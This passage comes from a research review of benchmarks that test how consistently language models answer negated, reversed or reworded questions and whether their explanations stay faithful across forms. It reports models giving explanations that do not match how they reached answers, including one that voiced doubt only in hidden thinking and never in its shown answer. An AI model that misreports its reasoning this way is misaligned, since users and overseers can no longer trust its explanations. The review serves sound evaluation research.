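The two states could be far apart and still be linked by a fixed operation, just as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" in some models. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for its forward version. They then trained a probe to tell these differences from differences between the states for two different facts. For the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't tell a reversal from a switch to an unrelated fact. For the masked model, it mostly confused reversals with switches to other facts about the same entity.

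The detailed findings are uncertain. By the distance measure, the left-to-right model groups facts about the same entity more tightly, but Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude from the probe that the masked model does. The probe also detects only linear patterns, so a nonlinear operation might still connect the two directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues' main conclusion is that these models store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. If so, correcting a fact in one direction may leave the old answer unchanged in the other.

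## What happens to answers under negation and rewording?

Reversing or renaming a relation changes one identifiable part of a question, but a "not" can go in several places and appear more than once. CRTBench (Controlled Reformulation Testing), Gu and Chen's 2026 benchmark, tests several of these cases separately. It has 350 families of five questions each, with 50 families for each of seven kinds of problem, from syllogisms to simple facts with several negations.

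| Version | Example | Right answer | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base question | If it is raining, the ground is wet. It is raining. Is the ground wet? | Yes | 350 |
| Contrapositive | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. It is raining. Is the ground wet? | Yes | 290 |
| Double negation | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes | 350 |
| Negation flip | Is the ground not wet? | No | 350 |
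| Passive voice | Is the ground made wet? | Yes | 300 |
| De Morgan's laws | "The door and the window aren't both open" becomes "The door isn't open or the window isn't open" | Same as base | 50 |
| Quantifier rewrite | "Not every bird flies" becomes "Some bird doesn't fly" | Same as base | 60 |

(The last two examples are invented, since Gu and Chen print none for those changes.)

The contrapositive of "if P, then Q" is "if not Q, then not P", which means the same thing but takes more work to use. Given "if it rains, the ground is wet" and "it is raining", a model can conclude directly that the ground is wet. Given the contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", the model has to infer that dry ground would mean no rain, and that the ground therefore can't be dry because it is raining.

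### Results by type of change

The results were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Base question right | All five right | Passive voice | Negation flip | Double negation | Contra-positive | Quantifier rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 72.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 91.7 |
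| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini made most of its errors on contraposition and double negation, and almost none on the passive versions. The gap was much smaller in other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the passive than on the contrapositive, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well on both. Every model scored 96% or above on De Morgan's laws.

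*Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, a separate benchmark of 493 question sets, also found models that affirmed a conditional but denied its contrapositive. GPT-4.1 did best of the 18 models tested, ahead of reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1. So o4-mini's lead on CRTBench may not mean that reasoning models are more consistent on every such test.

CRTBench uses the names of its changes loosely. In one family, the base question is whether it is true that cats are mammals. It has no conditional to contrapose, so the "contrapositive" is whether it would be incorrect to claim that cats are not mammals, which is closer to a double negation. The "passive" is whether the statement "cats are mammals" is accurate, which is an ordinary paraphrase. In another family, all dogs are mammals and an animal is a mammal, and the base question is whether the animal is necessarily a dog. The "negation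 flip" is whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The right answer to both questions is No. The answer key is correct in each case, but a single column of results may mix several logical operations. None of the printed passives swaps the two things in a relation, as "Y is exceeded by X" does for "X exceeds Y", so the high passive scores are little evidence that models handle converses well.

Some of the double negations also have two readings. "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" literally calls for a Yes. It can also be heard as a request to agree that the ground is dry, in which case the right answer is No. With three negations, the literal answer is No and the other reading gives Yes. CRTBench puts the negations in capitals, which favours the literal reading, but a model that took the other reading would fail both versions even if it understood every word. This may have contributed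 to GPT-5.4's result on the nested-negation families, where, without reasoning, it got all five questions right only 50% of the time.

### Difficulty or inconsistency?

The "all five right" column measures joint accuracy, not agreement, but the columns for particular changes appear to measure something else. Gu and Chen define them as the share of families in which the model answered both the base question and the altered one correctly. They can't have calculated them that way, because that share can't be higher than the share of base questions answered correctly. On the negation flip, which covers all 350 families, o4-mini scores 99.1%, but it got only 98.6% of the base questions right.

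The columns seem to count how often the altered answer agreed with the base answer, or reversed it for a flip, whether or not either was true. They also can't be plain accuracy on the altered questions, because GPT-5.4 with reasoning scores 95.4% on double negations despite getting at least 38 of the 350 wrong, which limits its accuracy to 89.1%. If so, these columns measure consistency, and the "family consistency" score does not, despite its name.

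They can also be used to check how surprising GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3% is. Multiplying its rates for the four main changes gives

0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

This calculation is rough because it assumes that failures on different changes are independent, and it combines rates from overlapping but different sets of families, only about 250 of which include all four changes. Still, 57% is close to the observed score. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning and for o4-mini, the same product is within two points of the observed score.

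Much of GPT-5.4-mini's gap may therefore come from the difficulty of the altered questions. The model finds contraposition and double negation hard, and a family of questions passes only if the model handles both. Its wrong answers still conflict with its right answer to the base question, but it may have failed to parse the harder sentences. A useful control, which Gu and Chen didn't include, would be a set of unrelated questions with equally complicated premises and equally many negations. If GPT-5.4-mini did as badly on those, inconsistency as such would explain little of the gap.

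*FormInv*, a study of paraphrased mathematical theorems, reached a similar conclusion about its own scores. The nine models' consistency rates ranged from 50% to 82%, mostly because differences in accuracy compound over about six paraphrases. But the rates were about nine points higher than independent errors would produce, because failures tend to fall on the same theorems. Claude Sonnet 4's failures on CRTBench also seem to cluster, since independent errors would produce a rate of about 79% and the observed rate is 86.9%.

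### Reasoning and "Cannot be determined"

Setting GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort to high raised its joint accuracy from 60.3% to 85.4%, with most of the improvement on contrapositives and double negations. Prompting it to reason step by step raised joint accuracy to only 61.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The larger GPT-5.4 got 303 of the 350 families entirely right with or without reasoning. The equal totals hide large changes in both directions, as the percentages of families with all five answers right show:

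| Kind of problem | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |
| Propositional logic | 86 | 100 |
| Quantifiers | 92 | 20 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws | 100 | 100 |
| Multi-step inference | 100 | 100 |

Without the quantifier families, reasoning would have raised the total from 85.7% to 97.7%.

The quantifier problems are about "all" and "some". Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to five of these 250 questions. With reasoning, it gave that answer 119 times, which was wrong every time according to the answer key. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution about valid inferences.

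That may be right, but if many of the quantifier questions go from "all" to "some", GPT-5.4 may instead have been applying the stricter convention of modern formal logic. Suppose a question states that all the guests wore hats and asks whether some guest wore a hat. Most people would say Yes. In modern formal logic, "all the guests wore hats" is true even if there were no guests, so "some guest wore a hat" doesn't follow and "Cannot be determined" is correct. Readers can't yet check which explanation is right, because Gu and Chen print families from three other categories but no quantifier family, and they plan to release the data only after the paper's acceptance.

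The answer isn't defensible in the printed families. In the one about dogs and mammals, the correct answer is No, because the question is whether the animal *must* be a dog. The mistake would be understandable there, since nobody can tell whether the animal is one. GPT-5.4 with reasoning got 98% of the conditional-fallacy families entirely right, so it can usually tell these questions apart. If it were generally cautious, it would presumably have done worse on those families too.

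The model would be inconsistent even if "Cannot be determined" were a defensible answer. It gave that answer to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 double negations, 26 negation flips and 26 quantifier rewrites, but to only five of the 50 questions in the remaining form. It can therefore have given that answer to all five forms in at most five families. In at least 35 of the 40 families it failed, it mixed "Cannot be determined" with a Yes or a No. If the five forms are equivalent, some of those answers must be wrong. But the uneven distribution is also a reason to check that the forms are equivalent.

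### Negated questions about harder judgements

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested negation on classifications that need some expertise. For example, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts class this as a question about courts. The Yes/No questions about it name either that category or a wrong one:

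| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No |
| Is this a consumer question? | No |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes |

Other versions end in "right?" or add a piece of evidence that points towards one category. There are 594 texts from law, finance and medicine, with an average of 63 Yes/No questions each. Kim and colleagues asked these questions of nine open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi families. The models had up to 70 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first.

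The models got 52.4% to 61.0% of the questions right. No model answered all the questions about any one text correctly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models lack "semantic systematicity" and that missing knowledge isn't the problem.

The zero is less informative than it seems, because even a model that got 95% of questions right, with errors scattered at random, would get all 63 right for only about 4% of texts. Each plain question has a negated partner with the opposite answer, so a model that always said Yes would score 50%, and the average scores are close to that.

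Some of the questions are also unclear. One template has the form "Given this evidence, is this not a courts question?", and the correct answer in the key is No when it is a courts question. Most English speakers would say Yes. Because a model has to get every version right, this template alone could bring a score to zero. Another template is "Is this a courts question, based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store ...?" The answer in the key is No because that evidence supports a different category, but a model could reasonably answer Yes because the text is about courts.

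For 30.8% of texts, Mistral 7B correctly answered every question whose right answer was Yes, far above the 2.0% expected if its errors were independent. There was no text for which it correctly answered every question whose right answer was No. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap, with 19.2% for Yes questions and 0.3% for No questions. These results suggest that both models tend to answer Yes even when a question is negated. Phi-3 leaned slightly towards No.

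Kim and colleagues also turned most of the texts into four-way multiple-choice questions without negation. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option 84.4% of the time when the wording suggested it, but only 34.3% of the time when the wording suggested a wrong one. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 67.3% and 61.0% in the same two conditions. Suggestions influenced the larger model much less, so that model also benefited less from correct suggestions.

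### Opposite words and requests for agreement

In FramingQA, the negated questions often also ask for agreement ("..., correct?"), so the two effects are hard to separate. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*. They rewrote Yes/No questions by substituting a synonym, substituting an antonym, adding an expression that seeks agreement, or adding a stronger one. "Is the lake deep?" could become "Is the lake shallow?" or "The lake is deep, isn't it?"

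Many of the open and commercial models tested became more likely to say Yes when the question sought agreement. The models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. Some of these tendencies existed before the models were trained as assistants, and that training didn't fully remove them. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise found that a Llama model without assistant training contradicted itself on swapped comparisons.

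Antonyms need the same care as ties. A lake of middling depth is neither deep nor shallow, so No to both questions is consistent.

The effect of asking for agreement also depends on how sure the user sounds. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on statements that ended in "right?" or "maybe?", such as a user's suggestion to choose a particular option. With one wording, 103 models agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", by an average of 27.3 points. Compared with a neutral question, "right?" significantly reduced agreement in 35 models. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, agreed 32 points less with "right?" and 14 points more with "maybe?". Part of the difference may be because "I should choose this, maybe?" is a weaker claim. The prompts asked for opinions, so the models may behave differently on factual questions.

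The instructions about how to answer can also affect the results. Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that an apparent bias in moral judgements comes from the order and wording of the answers, not from a change in the judgement. CRTBench always lists the permitted answers in the same order, so this order could have influenced its results.

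The direction of the bias varies between models. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of other texts, using a positive and a negative version of each question. The wording shifted their verdicts, and some model families tended to agree while others tended to reject. Averaging over all the models could therefore hide large biases in individual models.

### Answers that stay the same when they should change

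A model that changes its answer after a harmless rewording is too sensitive to form. A model can also have the opposite fault and keep its answer when the meaning has changed. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* with pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Madrid is the correct answer to the first question, so it is a wrong answer to the second, which has many correct answers.

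One study built 105,048 examples from six existing tests of facts, logic and images, and counted only the cases in which a model had answered the original question correctly. In 37% to 71% of these, the model gave the same answer after the question was negated. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, changed its answer only 48.0% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 60.3%. When models did change their answers, the new answer was usually of the right type, such as another city.

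A model might give the same answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" because it treats the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but people rarely ask such questions. Two of their other findings are harder to explain this way. Models tended to favour a particular answer under negation, such as Paris for capitals, and they repeated their original answer much more often when it was also the favoured one. They also repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, though this could also happen if they treated the "not" as a mistake.

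Yoon and colleagues traced the process inside four open models. When negation worked, it weakened the parts of the model that retrieve the original answer and strengthened those that promote a favoured alternative. If the suppression is too weak for a well-known answer such as "Madrid", the model still gives that answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also found suppression in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but concluded that these models rely more on building a representation of the whole negated phrase. For example, "not gas" would directly promote liquids and solids. They also found that the models contain components that process negation correctly, but that attention in the late layers overrides them with simpler shortcuts. Switching off those late components greatly improved accuracy. So at least these two models can process the "not" correctly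 and still give a wrong answer.

Andrieu and Sileo's test in modal logic avoids odd questions altogether, because the question stays the same and only a stated rule changes. The problems are about possible worlds, some of which are accessible from others. Accessibility is a relation, and many of the rules say what kind of relation it is. One pair of problems runs as follows:

- Premise: in the current world, the signal is active and the alarm is sounding.
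- Conclusion: from every world accessible from the current one, some world is accessible where the signal is active and the alarm is sounding.
- First rule: accessibility is reflexive (every world is accessible from itself) and symmetric.
- Second rule: accessibility is reflexive and transitive.

The conclusion follows under the first rule because symmetry guarantees a way back to the current world, but not under the second, because transitivity only combines steps in the same direction.

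On 400 pairs with rules about accessibility, and with reasoning mode off, Andrieu and Sileo found:

| Model | Both right | One right | Neither right | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23 | 368 | 9 | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 | 376 | 1 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73 | 323 | 4 | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 124 | 276 | 0 | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 284 | 114 | 2 | 84.3% |

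The two DeepSeek models hardly ever changed their answer when the rule changed. In an invariance test, this would have looked like near-perfect consistency.

Much of this seems to be a bias toward one answer. On problems whose only stated rule was reflexivity, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 98.8% of the time when the answer was Yes and 3.1% of the time when it was No. A preference for a familiar logic explains less. When Andrieu and Sileo left the rules out, the models answered as if particular familiar rules applied, but these defaults didn't reliably predict the models' mistakes once the rules were stated.

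With high reasoning effort, DeepSeek V4 Flash got both problems right in 92.5% of the 400 pairs, up from 5.8%. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 18.2% to 63.7% with medium effort. The prompts didn't change, so these models could follow the rules much better than their quick answers suggested.

A model can also react to the rule without using it properly. On another set of pairs, with rules about which objects exist in which worlds, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 94.8% without reasoning, but that set allowed models to answer from the rule alone. On similar pairs from the balanced core set, where this shortcut would score 50%, Terra scored 46.2%.

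The wording of the rules made a large difference too. Andrieu and Sileo gave Terra 50 of the accessibility pairs in three equivalent forms. Terra got both problems right in 38% of pairs when the prompt named the property, as in "symmetric", and in 44% when the whole problem was in formal notation. When the prompt defined the property in English, the score fell to 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, did slightly better with the definitions than with the names.

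## Do explanations follow the relation when the question changes form?

A model can answer every form of a question correctly and still give reasons that can't all be true. To detect this, a tester has to compare the explanations as well as the answers.

### Scoring a pair of explanations

The tester takes one explanation for each form and extracts the facts it cites, the rule that connects those facts to the relation, and the conclusion. The pair passes if:

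1. the facts in the two explanations could all be true together;
2. both explanations apply the same rule;
3. the conclusion changes, or stays the same, as the relation requires;
4. each conclusion follows from the facts and the rule given for it.

Suppose someone asks a model whether *Copper Moon* came out later than *Late Frost* (both films are invented). The model answers Yes, because *Copper Moon* had its first showing in 2004 and *Late Frost* in 1998, and the film with the later first showing came out later. The swapped question, whether *Late Frost* came out later than *Copper Moon*, should then get a No. Here are six explanations the model might give for its answer to that question:

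| Explanation for the swapped question | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Copper Moon* had its first showing in 2004 and *Late Frost* in 1998. | No | Follows the relation |
| *Copper Moon* had its first showing in 2004 and *Late Frost* in 2009. | Yes | Changed facts |
| What counts is when a film reached ordinary cinemas. *Copper Moon* did so in 2004, *Late Frost* only in 2006. | Yes | Switched rule |
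| *Copper Moon* had its first showing in 2004 and *Late Frost* in 1998. | Yes | Unflipped answer |
| The first showings were in 2004 and 1998, but *Late Frost* won more awards, so it must be the later film. | Yes | Invalid step |
| *Copper Moon* had its first showing in 2004 and *Late Frost* in 1987. | No | Right answer, incompatible facts |

A test of the answers alone would fail the four explanations that end in Yes, without distinguishing between them, and pass the other two. But the last explanation dates *Late Frost* to 1987, although the model had earlier dated it to 1998.

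The pair should also pass if the model answers No and explains that a character in *Copper Moon* watches *Late Frost* on television, since that explanation is compatible with the dates.

Explanations also vary when the question stays the same, so the tester needs to compare explanations within each form as a control. Ten responses to each question give 100 pairs of explanations across the two forms and 45 pairs within each form. If the date of *Late Frost* differs in as large a share of pairs within a form as across forms, the cause is probably that the model hasn't learned the date, not that the films were swapped.

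### Four patterns in flagged pairs

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for failures like these in pairs they had already flagged for a strong lean towards Yes or No. Two of the researchers read 227 flagged pairs, with all 20 responses to each, and developed categories as they read. A judge model then labelled the flagged pairs for every model in the study, and could give a pair several labels.

The facts in a model's explanations often change when the question is reversed. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered Yes when asked whether Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and also when the books were swapped. It gave *House of Leaves* about 700 pages throughout, but gave *The Great Hunt* over 800 pages in seven of the ten responses to the first question and about 600 in all ten responses to the swapped one.

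Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contradictory answers about the film *Puratchikkaaran* came about in the same way. In one response, the model dated the film to 1990, which made *Taal* (1999) the later film. In a response to the swapped question, it dated the film to 2013. The researchers also had the model produce a date on its own ten times, and eight of those dates were after 1999. Yet when they asked whether *Taal* came out later, the model dated *Puratchikkaaran* to before 1999 in all 25 responses. Random guesses from the same range would almost certainly have included a date after 1999. The model expressed doubt about the date in about a third of its thinking, but never in the answer it showed the user.

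A model can also switch its argument when the question is swapped. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes used ZIP codes to decide which of two Californian areas lay further west. In two of ten responses to one question, it answered Yes on the grounds that ZIP codes rise from west to east, and in three of ten responses to the swapped question, it answered Yes on the grounds that they rise from east to west.

In other pairs the reasoning stays the same but the answer doesn't flip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed Newport County on the eastern coast of Rhode Island, and Belknap County, New Hampshire, to the west of that coast. It then concluded that Belknap County is *not* west of Newport County. Half of its ten responses to this question had a fault of this kind, and none of its responses to the swapped question did. (Another of the published examples is doubtful. Gemini 1.5 Pro reasons that Deir Huwayt, in Syria,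 is south of Qabu Shamsiyah and answers No. Arcuschin and colleagues present this as a reply to the question of whether Qabu Shamsiyah is south of Deir Huwayt, but No does follow from the reasoning there.)

Older models made similar mistakes on questions about how one quantity changes with another. AlGhamdi, Nuamah and Bundy tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024 in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Qualitative Reasoning Tasks*. One response explained correctly that a rock a mile underground is hotter than a rock half a mile down, but chose "higher" for the temperature of the shallower rock. Another explained that water pressure increases with depth, but chose 1,500 feet over 500 feet as the easier test for a submarine. One of the study's prompts asked for the choice before the explanation, so the explanation could not correct the answer.

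The last pattern is an invalid reasoning step that appears in only one form of the question. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether an article about Pope Francis in Brazil came out before one about bombings in Iraq. Two of the ten responses included the argument that the article about the Pope was probably earlier because its date was easier to work out. The researchers found no such argument in the responses to the swapped question.

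### How common each pattern is

These are the results for the models with at least 30 flagged pairs, in per cent of those pairs:

| Model | Pairs labelled | Changed facts | Switched arguments | Unflipped answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 660 | 51.2 | 78.3 | 68.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 363 | 67.2 | 44.6 | 67.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 320 | 76.2 | 28.1 | 45.6 | 7.5 |
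| Qwen 32B | 220 | 99.1 | 19.1 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (baseline) | 159 | 73.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106 | 35.8 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 102 | 88.2 | 41.2 | 17.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 63 | 14.3 | 7.9 | 93.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60 | 68.3 | 21.7 | 31.7 | 1.7 |

("Other" includes invalid steps. The numbers of pairs differ a little from those implied by the main rates, most of all for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has about 89 flagged pairs in the main results.)

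GPT-4o-mini's percentages add up to 200, so its flagged pairs have two labels each on average. The models fail in different ways. Qwen 32B changed its facts in nearly every flagged pair, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom did, and its failures were mostly unflipped answers. A reader can catch an unflipped answer in a single response, but has to see both responses or look the fact up to catch a changed fact.

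The other seven entries in the study have between 2 and 15 labelled pairs each, too few for separate percentages to mean much. Together they have 70 pairs, and the judge found changed facts in 66 of them. So when the more consistent models contradicted themselves, they nearly always changed a fact, such as a date or an area.

Arcuschin and colleagues also counted how often a model switched arguments while keeping its facts the same, because differences in recall can't explain those cases. Among models with at least 30 flagged pairs, this happened in a median of 18% of pairs. Models changed their facts without switching arguments in a median of 52%.

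Those figures are only as good as the judge's labels, which the researchers compared with their own labels for the 227 pairs:

| Pattern | Agreement beyond chance (κ) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflipped answer | 0.50 | 0.523 | 0.951 |
| Changed facts | 0.38 | 0.794 | 0.963 |
| Switched arguments | 0.21 | 0.317 | 0.591 |
| Other | about 0 | 0.143 | 0.019 |

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Arcuschin and colleagues call the agreement moderate, but by the usual guidelines it is moderate only for unflipped answers. Precision and recall imply that the human readers used the label for switched arguments only about half as often as the judge did. The judge tended to count superficial changes of wording as new arguments and to miss deeper changes, such as a move from exact coordinates to rough regional rules. The percentages for switched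 arguments, including the 18%, are therefore weak evidence. The label for unflipped answers also has low precision, but when the researchers reviewed a sample of the disagreements, they found several unflipped answers that the judge had caught and they had missed.

They describe the judge as very reliable at telling whether a pair shows any pattern at all (leaving out unflipped answers), with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.931. But a judge that said "yes" to every pair would score about 0.92, because the published figures imply that the human readers found a pattern in about 85% of the pairs.

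### The Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro

Gemini 2.5 Flash still shows the clearest switch of argument, in its responses about the Indian river and the Argentine salt flat. The model got both locations right in both forms. It compared their latitudes, about 23° north and 24° south, to deny that the river is south of the salt flat. The same comparison leads to Yes for the swapped question, but many responses answered No because the places are on different continents. The model answered No in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 to the second, so a tester who drew one response to each at random would get two Nos about 62% of the time (0.99 × 0.63).

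In the terms of the scoring procedure, the facts match, the rule changes, and the conclusion stays the same when it should flip. Somebody who refused on principle to compare places on different continents could answer No to both questions without contradiction. But the model didn't raise that objection when a comparison of latitudes already led to No. Nor did its explanations acknowledge that the order of the places had made any difference. (Whether this proves that the explanations misreport how the model reached its answers is a further question.)

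### Right answers for incompatible reasons

The labels cover only flagged pairs, and a pair is flagged only if the model is much more accurate on one form than on the other. Cases where a model answers both forms correctly but for incompatible reasons are therefore not counted. There could be many such cases, since more than 86% of pairs went unflagged even for GPT-4o-mini.

In one published case study, GPT-4o was asked ten times whether Zhao E died earlier than Bernard degli Uberti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1133. It always answered correctly and described Zhao E as a warrior or heroine of the Eastern Han dynasty, which ended in 220. For the swapped question, it described her as a twelfth-century poet in six responses and as an empress in one. It still got seven of the ten answers right, once by saying that the poet died in 1131, two years before the cardinal.

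Seven responses changed Zhao E's identity and only three were wrong, so at least four of those right answers must have relied on a different Zhao E. The accuracies were 100% and 70%, a gap too small to meet the 50-point condition in the final version of the test. Still, one response noted that the name could refer to several people, so the problem may be an ambiguous question more than an inconsistent model.

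In a separate experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking solved 69 of 215 problems, and 13 of the 69 solutions contained a clearly illogical step that the model never acknowledged. In a similar case from a later Putnam exam, the model tried one example for n = 2, found that it failed, and declared that there were no solutions for any n of 2 or more, which happened to be right. A right answer can therefore come with bad reasoning, but each problem had only one form, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning would have changed if the question had changed form.

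To close the gap, a tester would have to apply all four checks to every pair, including those with two right answers. The three studies below examine the link between explanation and answer in other ways.

### Does the explanation support its own answer?

A good explanation for Yes shouldn't explain No equally well. Zhao and Daumé (2025) turned this idea into a score in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*. Their models had to judge whether a hotel or product review was genuine or fake and then explain the verdict. In one example, GPT-4 cites a hotel review's positive language as evidence that the review is genuine and, when given the opposite verdict, as evidence that it is fake.

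The score compares the model's confidence in its answer with and without the explanation:

score = log [P(answer, given explanation) / P(opposite, given explanation)] − log [P(answer) / P(opposite)]

Both terms also depend on the question. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.80 without the explanation and 0.95 with it, the score is log 19 − log 4, or about 1.6. If the explanation instead lowers the probability to 0.60, the score is about −1.0. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation inconsistent if its score is below 0 and consistent only if its score is above 2.

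The three open models tested had first been trained to detect fake reviews, because the original versions did little better than guessing. The scores were below 0 for 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's.

These percentages may be too high. A well-trained classifier is often almost certain of its answer, which leaves much more room for its confidence to fall than to rise. If adding the explanation lowers a model's confidence from 0.999 to 0.99, the score is −2.3, even though the model is still almost certain. Any unfamiliar text in the prompt might cause a drop of that size. The scores also depend on the prompt's wording. Across three versions of the prompt, the rank correlations between scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, which Zhao and Daumé call relatively robust.

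Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to give better explanations. For each review, they sampled 80 explanations of the model's verdict and ranked them by score. They used direct preference optimization to train the model to favor the best explanations over the worst. Average scores rose by between 1.8 and 6.6 points. They also report this as an improvement of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages mean little when scores can be positive or negative. Mistral's average on the hotel reviews was still negative after training.

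Higher scores don't guarantee that an explanation describes how the model decided. To test this, Zhao and Daumé trained a second model, the student, on 10 or 20 of the first model's verdicts together with its explanations. They measured how well the student predicted the first model's verdicts on new reviews without seeing explanations. The student's F1 score was between 1.5 and 9.7 points higher after learning from the improved explanations than from the ordinary ones. The largest gain was for Yi-1.5 on product reviews, from 75.5 to 85.2. So the improved explanations carried more information about the model's verdicts, at least for this task.

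For comparisons, the score should detect an explanation that favors neither answer, such as "both films came out around the turn of the century". It should also detect an answer that stays the same when it should flip, since the explanation would support the opposite answer. It would miss facts that change between explanations. If a model dates *Late Frost* to 1998 in one explanation and 2009 in another, each date strongly supports a different answer, so both explanations would score well. The score also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

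### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems from seven tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and legal decisions. A judge model read each output and recorded the answer supported by the reasoning, the answer supported by any closing explanation, and the answer the model gave. If these differ and the model doesn't identify the reason for the change, the output is "stance-inconsistent".

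Each problem also came with flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In a second run, Han and colleagues put this reasoning at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They count a model as faithful on a problem only if both runs are consistent and the inserted reasoning changes either the answer or the direction of the reasoning that follows.

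By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Mistral's Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. The average share across models was 24.2% on code, 28.1% on mathematics and 70.2% on legal decisions.

Most of the failures came after the researchers had inserted the flawed reasoning, and inconsistency in untouched outputs was comparatively rare, so this doesn't mean that half of these models' ordinary explanations conflict with their answers. A typical failure was a silent correction, in which the model moved from the flawed reasoning to a different answer without pointing out the mistake. A user would often prefer that to a wrong answer that follows from the flawed reasoning. An open correction can also fail under the formula. If a model points out the inserted error and returns to its original answer, neither its reasoning nor its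 answer has changed direction, so the formula counts the insertion as having had no effect.

Reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct final answers, lowered the share of faithful outputs in two 7-billion-parameter models that had previously been trained only on worked examples. The share fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3. Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two, which could easily be due to chance.

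The judge identified which answer a passage supported with an F1 score of 0.952 against human readings. It seems much less reliable at labelling patterns, perhaps because deciding whether two arguments differ is harder.

For a relation, the consistency check would catch an answer that doesn't flip when it should. It would pass both of Gemini's explanations about the Ajay River, since each supports the No it accompanies. But the insertion could provide information that comparing forms can't. A tester could start the model's reasoning with a false date for *Late Frost* and see whether the answer changes. If the model neither changes its answer nor questions the date, the dates in its explanations probably don't determine its answers.

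### Do explanations help predict other answers?

Tests that count errors find fewer of them as models improve. The best model in Arcuschin and colleagues' test had only two flagged pairs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a measure that doesn't depend on errors. If an explanation is faithful, knowing it should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

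They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of which require a prediction about a person based on a short description. For example, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The related question describes another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age and type of chest pain. Five other models then predict the first model's answer to the related question, once given only its original answer and once given its explanation too.

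The result is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

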